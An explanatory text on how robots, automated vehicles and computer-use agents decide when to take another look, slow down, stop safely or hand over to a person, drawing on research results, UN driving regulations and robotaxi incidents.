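Asking at once still has a loss of 1, so a second look is worthwhile only if the chance that a shared fault makes it a copy of the first is below about 4%. In the last row, the robot learns nothing from the second look and then delivers with unjustified confidence. This is worse than delivering straight away because the look adds to the loss.

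Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, accounted for this kind of copying when planning a robot's route. Their robotic wheelchair looked for doors and signs on its way to a goal. It chose a route by adding a penalty for travel to the expected penalty for wrongly accepting or rejecting an object. In their simpler model, the chance that a new reading is independent grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint, and reaches 100% at three metres. Under this model, the delivery robot would have to move about 2.9 metres before a second reading was worth taking.

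In a simulation with two signs and two misleading objects, 93% of the signs that Velez and colleagues' planner accepted were real, and it found 72% of the real ones. For a planner that treated every reading as independent, the figures were 54% and 43%. They attribute the second planner's poor result to overconfidence from nearby readings, but it also planned over a coarser map. Their planner wasn't consistently better, since with several doors it accepted more false objects than the other one did.

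### Robots that explore until they can answer

Choosing a view is harder when the robot doesn't know where the evidence is. In embodied question answering, a robot must explore an unfamiliar home until it can answer a question such as "Is the dishwasher open?" *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) extended the conformal method behind KnowNo to this problem.

The robot builds a map from depth readings and marks the boundaries between explored and unexplored space. At each stop, it labels up to three open spots in the camera image with letters and prompts a VLM to choose which one to explore. It also prompts the VLM to judge whether any direction in view is worth exploring. The probabilities of these answers become weights on the map, and the robot is more likely to head for a boundary with a high weight.

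To decide when to stop, the robot gets two more numbers from the VLM: a probability for each possible answer, and a relevance, which is the probability of "yes" when asked whether the current view is enough to answer confidently. Each answer then gets a score:

score = relevance × (answer probability − 1)

Suppose the VLM gives "closed" a probability of 0.05 while the robot faces a blank wall, and that view has a relevance of 0.05. The score is 0.05 × (−0.95), or about −0.05. If the robot faces the dishwasher instead, a view with a relevance of 0.9, the same probability gives a score of about −0.86. With a cut-off of −0.5, only the second view rules out "closed". The robot stops when one answer is left.

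As with KnowNo, Ren and colleagues set the cut-off using whole tasks, in this case searches for the answers to 300 questions.

On 200 test questions, the robot needed about 71% of the maximum number of steps to reach 58% accuracy. With a simple threshold on relevance, it needed 85%. A rule based only on how concentrated the answer probabilities were did much worse, because the VLM often gave confident answers when the robot was facing an empty wall.

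The gain in steps is useful, but accuracy stayed near 60% even with the maximum number of steps. Ren and colleagues found that the VLM often answered wrongly when the right object was in full view, and another look of the same kind can't fix that error.

### What later robots gained

An overconfident choice of direction can also waste steps. In *Prune-Then-Plan*, Frahm, Patel and colleagues (2025) observed robots moving back and forth as the VLM's top-scoring direction changed. They used the VLM only to discard bad directions, by comparing its scores with those it had given to directions people had labelled as bad. The robot then went to the nearest remaining option. On the OpenEQA benchmark, this raised the answer score from 29.2 to 34.3 out of 100 and made the paths much smoother. On EXPRESS-Bench, the answer score rose only from 37.8 to 39.5, and path efficiency hardly changed.

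In *FAST-EQA* (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026), a language model works out which rooms matter, and the robot goes through doorways towards them. Once in a relevant room, the robot repeatedly asks GPT-4o whether it can answer yet. In *ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes programs that combine navigation, object search, visual inspection and a memory of places. The agent itself judges when it has enough evidence.

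The table compares the systems on the questions that Ren and colleagues introduced. The step budget grows with the size of the home and is 30 steps for 100 square metres.

| System | Accuracy | Share of step budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 58.4% | 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 69.2% | 65% |
| Cheng and colleagues, told to save steps | 72.2% | 11% |
| Cheng and colleagues, told to be thorough | 78.8% | 22% |
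| Cheng and colleagues, after practice, high effort | 81.2% | 25% |

In a home of 100 square metres, the last system would take seven or eight steps, compared with about 16 for the first. In "practice", the agent revised its notes and programs over 17 rounds of questions about other homes, while the underlying models stayed the same.

The newer systems use much stronger models, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from better decisions about where to look. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison on 150 other questions, because it tests both methods with the same model, GPT-6.1-sol. SuperNav-1.5 answered 87.3% correctly and the FAST-EQA method answered 55.3%, so the exploration method and the robot's memory still matter.

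Looking more doesn't always help much. On questions involving several objects, Cheng and colleagues' practised agent was right 64.9% of the time using 8% of its step budget, and 65.5% of the time at high effort, using 22%. If each step takes significant time or resources, almost none of the extra steps were worth taking.

### A program that watches the screen

Computer-use agents usually wait a fixed time after each action before taking the next screenshot. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that no single wait suits every action. In their desktop tests, half of the screens settled within 1.2 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15 seconds.

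Their system, NightWatch, adds a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that watches the screen at ten frames a second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog box has appeared, with a probability. Simple thresholds turn these probabilities into actions at three points:

- While the agent is reasoning, NightWatch looks for a new dialog, an error or a change of page. If the probability of any of these reaches 0.5, it cancels the reasoning and gives the agent a new screenshot.
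- Before it sends an action, it compares the target area in the agent's screenshot with the same area now. If the probability that the target has gone, changed or become covered reaches 0.8, it discards the action. A new dialog has the same effect.
- After the action, it waits until the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds. It then takes the next screenshot if the probability that the screen has settled is at least 0.99 and the probability that it is still loading is below 0.5.

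A screen that has stopped changing may still be loading. Su and colleagues therefore trained the model on recordings, in which they labelled a screen as settled if nothing changed during the next second.

In one test, the agent had to click a cyan square in a set of rotating colours. The colours moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch gave a 97% probability that the target was gone and discarded the click. The agent's next click was right.

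The table shows results for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the larger of the two agents tested, on 100 desktop tasks and 49 tasks on changing web pages.

| Measure | Fixed wait | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Total time per desktop task | 666 s | 615 s |
| Time outside the agent's reasoning | 197 s | 133 s |
| Steps based on a screenshot taken too early | 9.6% | 2.6% |
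| Steps where the screen changed before the action | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Cost of the agent's model per task | 2.10 cents | 2.16 cents |
| Web tasks completed | 39.5% | 44.2% |

The time saving is the most reliable result. Success rates varied by four or five points between runs, so the gain on web tasks could be due to chance. The smaller agent showed no gain on web tasks. The fall in outdated actions also looks larger than it is, because the measure counts significant changes anywhere on the screen. Changes at the target affected only 1.2% of targeted desktop actions with a fixed wait and 0.8% with NightWatch.

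Without the check before each action, the target had changed in 15.9% of targeted actions on the web tasks, compared with 3.6% for the full system. The check takes about a quarter of a second. A check that quick can be worth running before every action, without first estimating whether the agent needs it.

Running NightWatch adds a small overhead. It needs its own graphics processor, and on desktop tasks it discards about 2.5 seconds of the agent's reasoning per task. It also checks only whether a view is current, so an agent could still misread a blurred total on a screen that NightWatch correctly classified as settled.

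### Endless checking

An agent that looks until its confidence passes a threshold may never stop if the view can't provide enough information. Velez and colleagues compared their planner, which took travel into account, with one that kept photographing every possible object, including false detections caused by lights, until its confidence was high enough. In five real trials with a sign, the confidence-threshold planner made no errors but travelled 103 metres on average. Velez and colleagues' planner averaged 35 metres, but it found 80% of the signs, and 70% of the objects it accepted were signs. Whether the shorter route was better depends on how serious an error would be.

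A limit on the number of looks keeps an agent from looking indefinitely. NightWatch can cancel reasoning at most twice per step and discard at most two actions, and it waits no more than ten seconds after an action. The agent's behavior at the limit matters as much as the limit itself. In *Explore until Confident*, a robot that runs out of steps gives the most probable answer from its most relevant view, even if several answers remain possible. If a person is available, a robot should usually ask at that point, because its search has not settled the question.

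An agent can also stop looking too early. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers varied between runs and sometimes ended a search before the robot had enough evidence. *EfficientEQA* (2024) instead stops the search when one image stands out from all the earlier ones. That could work well when the robot finally reaches the room with the missing object, but glare might also make an image stand out.

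### Looking where confidence is easy to raise

An agent that chooses where to look by how much each look raises its confidence may prefer useless looks. In the house-number example, an independent second reading lifts the robot's confidence above 0.95 in 74% of cases. If the second reading always copies the first and the robot wrongly treats it as independent, its confidence passes 0.95 every time. The copy also requires no movement, so it would seem to take less effort and work better.

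The confident answers in front of blank walls show how this can happen with real models. Accuracy scores may not reveal it, because a model can often guess correctly. In *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026), GPT-4o scored 35.9 out of 100 on questions about homes without seeing any images. The method from *Explore until Confident* scored 46.9 and the paper's own method scored 55.9, so much of each score may not depend on looking. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) found an agent whose answer accuracy hid a complete failure to navigate. It recommends scoring navigation and answers separately, and stores each question with the images that support its answer.

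A planner can avoid this problem by choosing observations whose results would differ depending on which answer is correct. For the house number, that means looking from another angle or using a different sensor. Engineers can also replace the second image with a blank one and check that the agent's confidence doesn't rise.

### When the scene changes during the look

A delay can cancel out the benefit of a second look. The earlier crossing has a 5% chance of changing each second. Suppose two good readings have raised a vehicle's confidence that the crossing is empty from 0.80 to 0.973. After 6.5 seconds without a new reading, its confidence should fall to 0.74, lower than after the first reading.

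Computer-use agents often act on screenshots that are several seconds old. Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and action on desktop tasks. Their system, NightWatch, helps because its last check is quick and comes just before the action, but it can't make the agent think faster. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the agent failed in every run, with or without NightWatch. It took about nine seconds to generate each step on those tasks, and the message or game piece it needed often changed sooner. When NightWatch restarted the agent's reasoning with a new screenshot, that screenshot could also be outdated before the agent finished.

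## When is it safe to slow down, stop or hand over to a person?

Slowing down is usually safe if an agent has an accurate estimate of how far it can see and starts early enough. Stopping is safe only in some places. Handing over works only if the person has time to respond and can see better than the agent. Driverless taxis that stopped or waited for help have blocked streets in San Francisco, and two people have died in Teslas that were standing still in freeway lanes. Software agents have a similar problem when they stop halfway through a payment.

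### A speed that matches the view

A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance it can see. It travels v × t metres before the brakes act, where v is its speed and t is the time it needs to detect a hazard and respond. Braking at a constant rate a then takes another v²/(2a) metres. If the visible distance is d, the vehicle is safe when

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the highest safe speed gives

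v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

The table shows this speed in km/h for firm braking with a one-second response, for a slower response and for a slippery road.

| Visible distance | t = 1 s, a = 5 m/s² | t = 2 s, a = 5 m/s² | t = 1 s, a = 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| 30 m | 47 | 36 | 39 |
| 15 m | 30 | 21 | 25 |

The safe speed falls smoothly as the viewing distance d shrinks, so the vehicle doesn't need a cut-off at which its behaviour suddenly changes. But d is also an estimate. Suppose a vehicle doing 72 km/h estimates that it can see 60 metres when it can see only 30. If a stopped car comes into view at 30 metres, the vehicle travels 20 metres before it starts braking and hits the car at about 62 km/h.

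The visible distance also depends on the object. In the fog formula used earlier, contrast shrinks exponentially with distance. If a detector needs 10% contrast and visibility is 100 metres, it can find a black car up to 59 metres away, but a pedestrian in a grey coat with only 30% contrast in clear air up to just 28 metres away. The safe speeds for those distances are 71 and 45 km/h, so the vehicle should choose its speed for the pedestrian, even while it is detecting cars much further away.

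Two assumptions make the formula optimistic. It treats the obstacle as stationary, but on a narrow road with an oncoming car at the same speed, each driver has only half the visible distance to stop in, which lowers the safe speed from 72 km/h to 47 km/h. It also assumes that the vehicle has already slowed down when visibility drops. Slowing gently from 72 to 47 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 58 metres, so the vehicle has to start braking before it reaches the thick fog.

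### Margins that widen with the expected error

Robots that move among shelves and people can use a similar rule, called a control barrier function. Engineers define a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and the controller limits how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

For a robot driving towards a shelf, h could be the distance to the shelf minus a margin of half a metre. With γ = 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at up to 2 m/s when the shelf is 4.5 metres away, and has to slow down steadily as it gets closer.

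Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted this rule to perception that makes mistakes. Their version adds an allowance for the largest error that perception could make. For the robot and the shelf, a simplified version is:

speed ≤ 0.5 × (measured distance − largest error − 0.5)

At a measured distance of 4.5 metres, a possible error of 1 metre lowers the speed limit from 2 to 1.5 m/s, and a possible error of 4 metres lowers it to zero. The limit therefore falls as the robot's view gets worse, provided the error estimate grows too.

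If the estimate is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the controller allows for an error of 0.2 metres, but a smeared lens makes everything look 2 metres further away than it is. The robot will hit the shelf at 0.65 m/s while its software still reports a gap of 2 metres. KEPT's fog classes, described earlier, are one way to keep the estimate up to date.

A wider margin also can't protect an object that the detector misses completely, because there is no measured distance to correct. The robot instead has to limit its speed based on the distance at which it would notice an object, as in the formula for vehicles.

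### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

If slowing down isn't enough, a vehicle needs a fallback. The SAE J3016 standard, the source of the usual vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the driver supervises the whole time. At Level 3, the system drives and the person must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must carry out the fallback itself.

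The fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. How the vehicle gets there depends on where it is and what went wrong. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once.

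"Minimal" here means the lowest risk still available. If the hard shoulder is full or the car can no longer detect it, the best remaining option may be dangerous.

### What the UN rules for motorway driving require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns some of this into law for cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. A driver must be available to take over.

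The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the sensors can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. The manufacturer declares a top speed based on the forward range. The system must then set its own speed limit for the current weather and the state of its sensors, and be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed up to that limit. At 130 km/h, with a one-second response and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs a forward detection range of about 167 metres.

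The system must also check its detection range continuously. One example of a check in the regulation is whether the system has detected an object at the declared distance at least once since the vehicle started. A car could pass that check in clear air and then drive into fog, so it needs further checks during the trip.

When the system can't continue, it issues a takeover request:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
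|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with sound or vibration, keeps driving and may slow down |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins to stop if the driver hasn't taken over |
| While stopping | Flashes its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |

Bad weather is one of the regulation's examples of an unplanned event, and the system must issue the request for such events as soon as it detects the problem. If the car held 130 km/h for the first ten seconds, it would cover 361 metres, then another 163 metres while braking. It would therefore need to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after detecting the problem.

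Handing over to a person works if the view worsens slowly or the system notices early. The car may begin to stop immediately after a severe failure, but losing one sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. If mud covers a camera, whether the car can safely drive for ten more seconds depends on what the remaining sensors can detect.

The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest. A car approved for more than 60 km/h has to be able to change lanes to do this, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If a lane change isn't possible, it stops in its lane. The system then switches off and won't work again until someone restarts the vehicle. This restart requirement is much stricter than the two-threshold rule described earlier.

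These details come from the version that took effect in January 2023. Some may have changed since then, because the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists several later sets of amendments, the most recent from January 2026.

### Newer rules for driverless vehicles

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, including vehicles with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, says the rules separate systems that rely on a person as a fallback from those that don't. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which the new rules call a "mitigated risk condition".

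The rules come in two parallel forms, and one of them, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect after that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but it may have been referring to the other form.

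The new rules seem to specify when a vehicle must reach the mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops, according to proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle could, for example, stop in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

That choice affects safety statistics. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the text did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place and did not define "unsafe place". If the final version kept this gap, a car that stopped in a fast lane could count as having completed its fallback.

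### How long drivers need

Drivers usually respond to a takeover request within a few seconds, but they need much longer to regain steady control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone. They responded faster in urgent situations, so a short average doesn't mean a short warning is enough.

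In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers who took over in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most people to take the wheel, but probably not to drive as well as they did before.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the ones most at risk. Suppose half of all drivers take over within 3 seconds and 95% within 8, with times following a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. These invented figures give:

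| Warning time | Drivers who take over in time |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 25% |
| 4 s | 69% |
| 6 s | 88% |
| 10 s | 98% |

A sudden handover is therefore dangerous in itself. A person who may have been reading has to take over from the software and immediately judge speed, distance and traffic. The last-moment FSD alerts described earlier would have left drivers with hardly any of the time they needed.

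Slowing down while asking the driver to take over gives the driver more time. Suppose a car at 108 km/h is 150 metres from the point where someone has to be in control. At constant speed, it gets there in 5 seconds. If it brakes at 3 m/s² to 54 km/h and then holds that speed, it takes 7.5 seconds. With the invented response times, the share of drivers who take over too late falls from 20% to 6%.

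Extra time won't help if the person can't see either. A driver looks through the same fog as the car's cameras, and a remote operator may be watching video from the same smeared lens. With the penalties used earlier for Chow's rule (1 for asking and 20 for an error), if the person is wrong 30% of the time, the confidence needed to act alone falls from 0.95 to 0.65. Neither acting alone nor handing over is a good option then, so the vehicle should first look for a slower or safer way to proceed.

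### When every car asks at once

Driverless taxis have no driver to hand over to, so they may ask remote staff for help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that several Waymo taxis had stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

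Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's own account. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

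Each request may have been sensible for the car that made it, but one event affected many cars at the same time. For example, a support centre with 20 people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests a minute cause almost no waiting. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes.

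The penalty for requesting confirmation therefore depends on how many other cars are requesting it. If a long wait in a junction raises that penalty from 1 to 5, and an error still has a penalty of 20, the confidence a car needs to act alone should fall from 0.95 to 0.75. But lowering a safety threshold during an emergency is uncomfortable, and it's better to give the cars information that makes them more likely to be right. Waymo announced an update that does this by telling its cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The company didn't say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so its account doesn't show how much of the congestion the requests caused.

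According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some of the taxis were also blocking other taxis. Clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Waymo's cars had trouble again on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger in another Waymo reported that the car had pulled over more than 10 times in 90 minutes and that he could no longer reach support.

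According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., roughly 40 minutes after these reports. Waymo said it had followed the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) also attributes the suspension to the rain and flooding.

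These reports don't include what the cars detected or how confident they were. Driving on could have been worse, since firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater the same morning. But a stop that protects the passengers can create a hazard for everyone else, and a car that evaluates only its own next move won't account for that hazard.

The next time, the company acted earlier and paused the whole service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the storm forecast, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Keeping cars in the depot avoids the problem of where to stop, but it leaves people without rides even if the storm turns out to be mild. The same report says California had temporarily banned Waymo from freeways that month after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone instead of stopping.

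Stopping is most dangerous on fast roads. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Tesla Model 3s that stood still in live freeway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. In Florida, a lorry clipped one and pushed it into a second lorry. In the Arizona crash mentioned earlier, a pickup hit the other from behind, and both Tesla drivers died in the crashes.

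Tesla redacted the accounts of what happened and the software versions from its reports to the regulator, so the public record doesn't show why the cars stopped. The cause could have been a false alarm, a deliberate fallback, something the driver did or a mechanical fault. The crashes are not evidence that either car had lost its view.

A stopped car can be hit from behind. The danger is greater in fog, because the fog that made the car stop also hides it from the traffic behind. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who can see only 60 metres ahead, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² will hit the stopped car at about 76 km/h.

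The danger of stopping in a lane also lasts as long as the car stays there. Suppose a car could creep 300 metres to an exit with a 0.1% chance of a crash, or stop in its lane, where the chance is 0.05% per minute. If help takes 20 minutes, stopping carries a total crash risk of about 1%, ten times the risk of creeping to the exit. With these invented figures, stopping is safer only if help arrives in less than two minutes.

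### Safe stopping points in software

A computer-use agent can't block a road, but it can stop in a bad place. Take the agent that pays invoices from blurred scans. It fills in a form, clicks "Pay", waits for confirmation and marks the invoice as paid. What it leaves behind depends on when it stops:

| Last completed step | State if the agent stops | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Form filled in | An unsent draft | Very little |
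| "Pay" clicked, no confirmation seen | Unknown | Someone tries again and pays twice |
| Payment confirmed | Money sent, but invoice still open | The next run pays it again |
| Invoice marked as paid | Finished | Very little |

The first and last rows are safe stopping points. The agent should therefore check before clicking "Pay" that it can see well enough to reach the end, not just to make the next click. If the total is unreadable, it should ask a person while the payment is still a draft.

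Software engineers have several ways to make such sequences safer. A database can group changes into a transaction, which applies all of them or none. An agent that edits a file can work on a copy, check it and then replace the original in one operation. A payment can carry a unique reference, so that a bank that supports this will reject a duplicate request. Some actions can only be offset afterwards, as a refund offsets a mistaken payment. Others, such as sending a confidential email, can't be reversed at all, so an agent should require the clearest view before taking them.

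If the view fails between two safe points, continuing can be better than stopping. Suppose the payment has gone through, but the screen is so blurred that the agent is only 90% sure which invoice to mark. Marking the wrong one has a penalty of 5 because someone must correct it. Asking has a penalty of 1. If the agent leaves no record, there is a 10% chance of a second payment, which has a penalty of 20.

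- Continue: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5
- Stop and ask, with no record: 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3
- Stop and ask, with a clear record that cuts the chance of a second payment to 1%: 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.2

The agent should continue in this case. If it were only 70% sure, continuing would have an expected penalty of 1.5, and it should instead leave a record and ask. Without the record, it should still continue, so a good log can make asking the better choice.

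The agent also needs a fresh view of the screen when it resumes, because a person may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime, or the form may have expired. It should check which steps are complete instead of relying on its memory of the old screen.

### What to put in a handover message

A message such as "Help needed with invoice" leaves the person to work out almost everything. A more useful one would be:

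> I haven't sent the payment for invoice 4471 because the scan is blurred and the total could be 1,340 or 1,840 (image attached). The supplier's details are filled in. Could you enter the total or cancel? The form closes at 15:20, and the payment will stay unsent if nobody answers by then.

A good handover message tells the person what the agent has already done, which fact is missing, what the possible answers are and what will happen if they don't reply. That outcome should be a safe stopping point, because the person may be away.

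The attached image is more useful to the person than a confidence figure. If the message gave only "1,340, 90% confident", the person might approve it without looking at the scan, and in the earlier tests stated confidence often stayed near 90% when an image was unreadable. Including both possible totals shows the person what to check. If the original invoice is available, a link to it would be better still, because the person may not be able to read the blurred scan either.

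How long a handover request should be depends on how much time the person has. An office worker can read six sentences, but a driver can't, which is why United Nations rules for motorway driving rely on lights, sounds and vibration. A remote operator has more time than a driver but less than an office worker, and might need live video, one question and two buttons. If a handover is likely to need more explanation than that, the car should ask earlier, while it can still drive safely.
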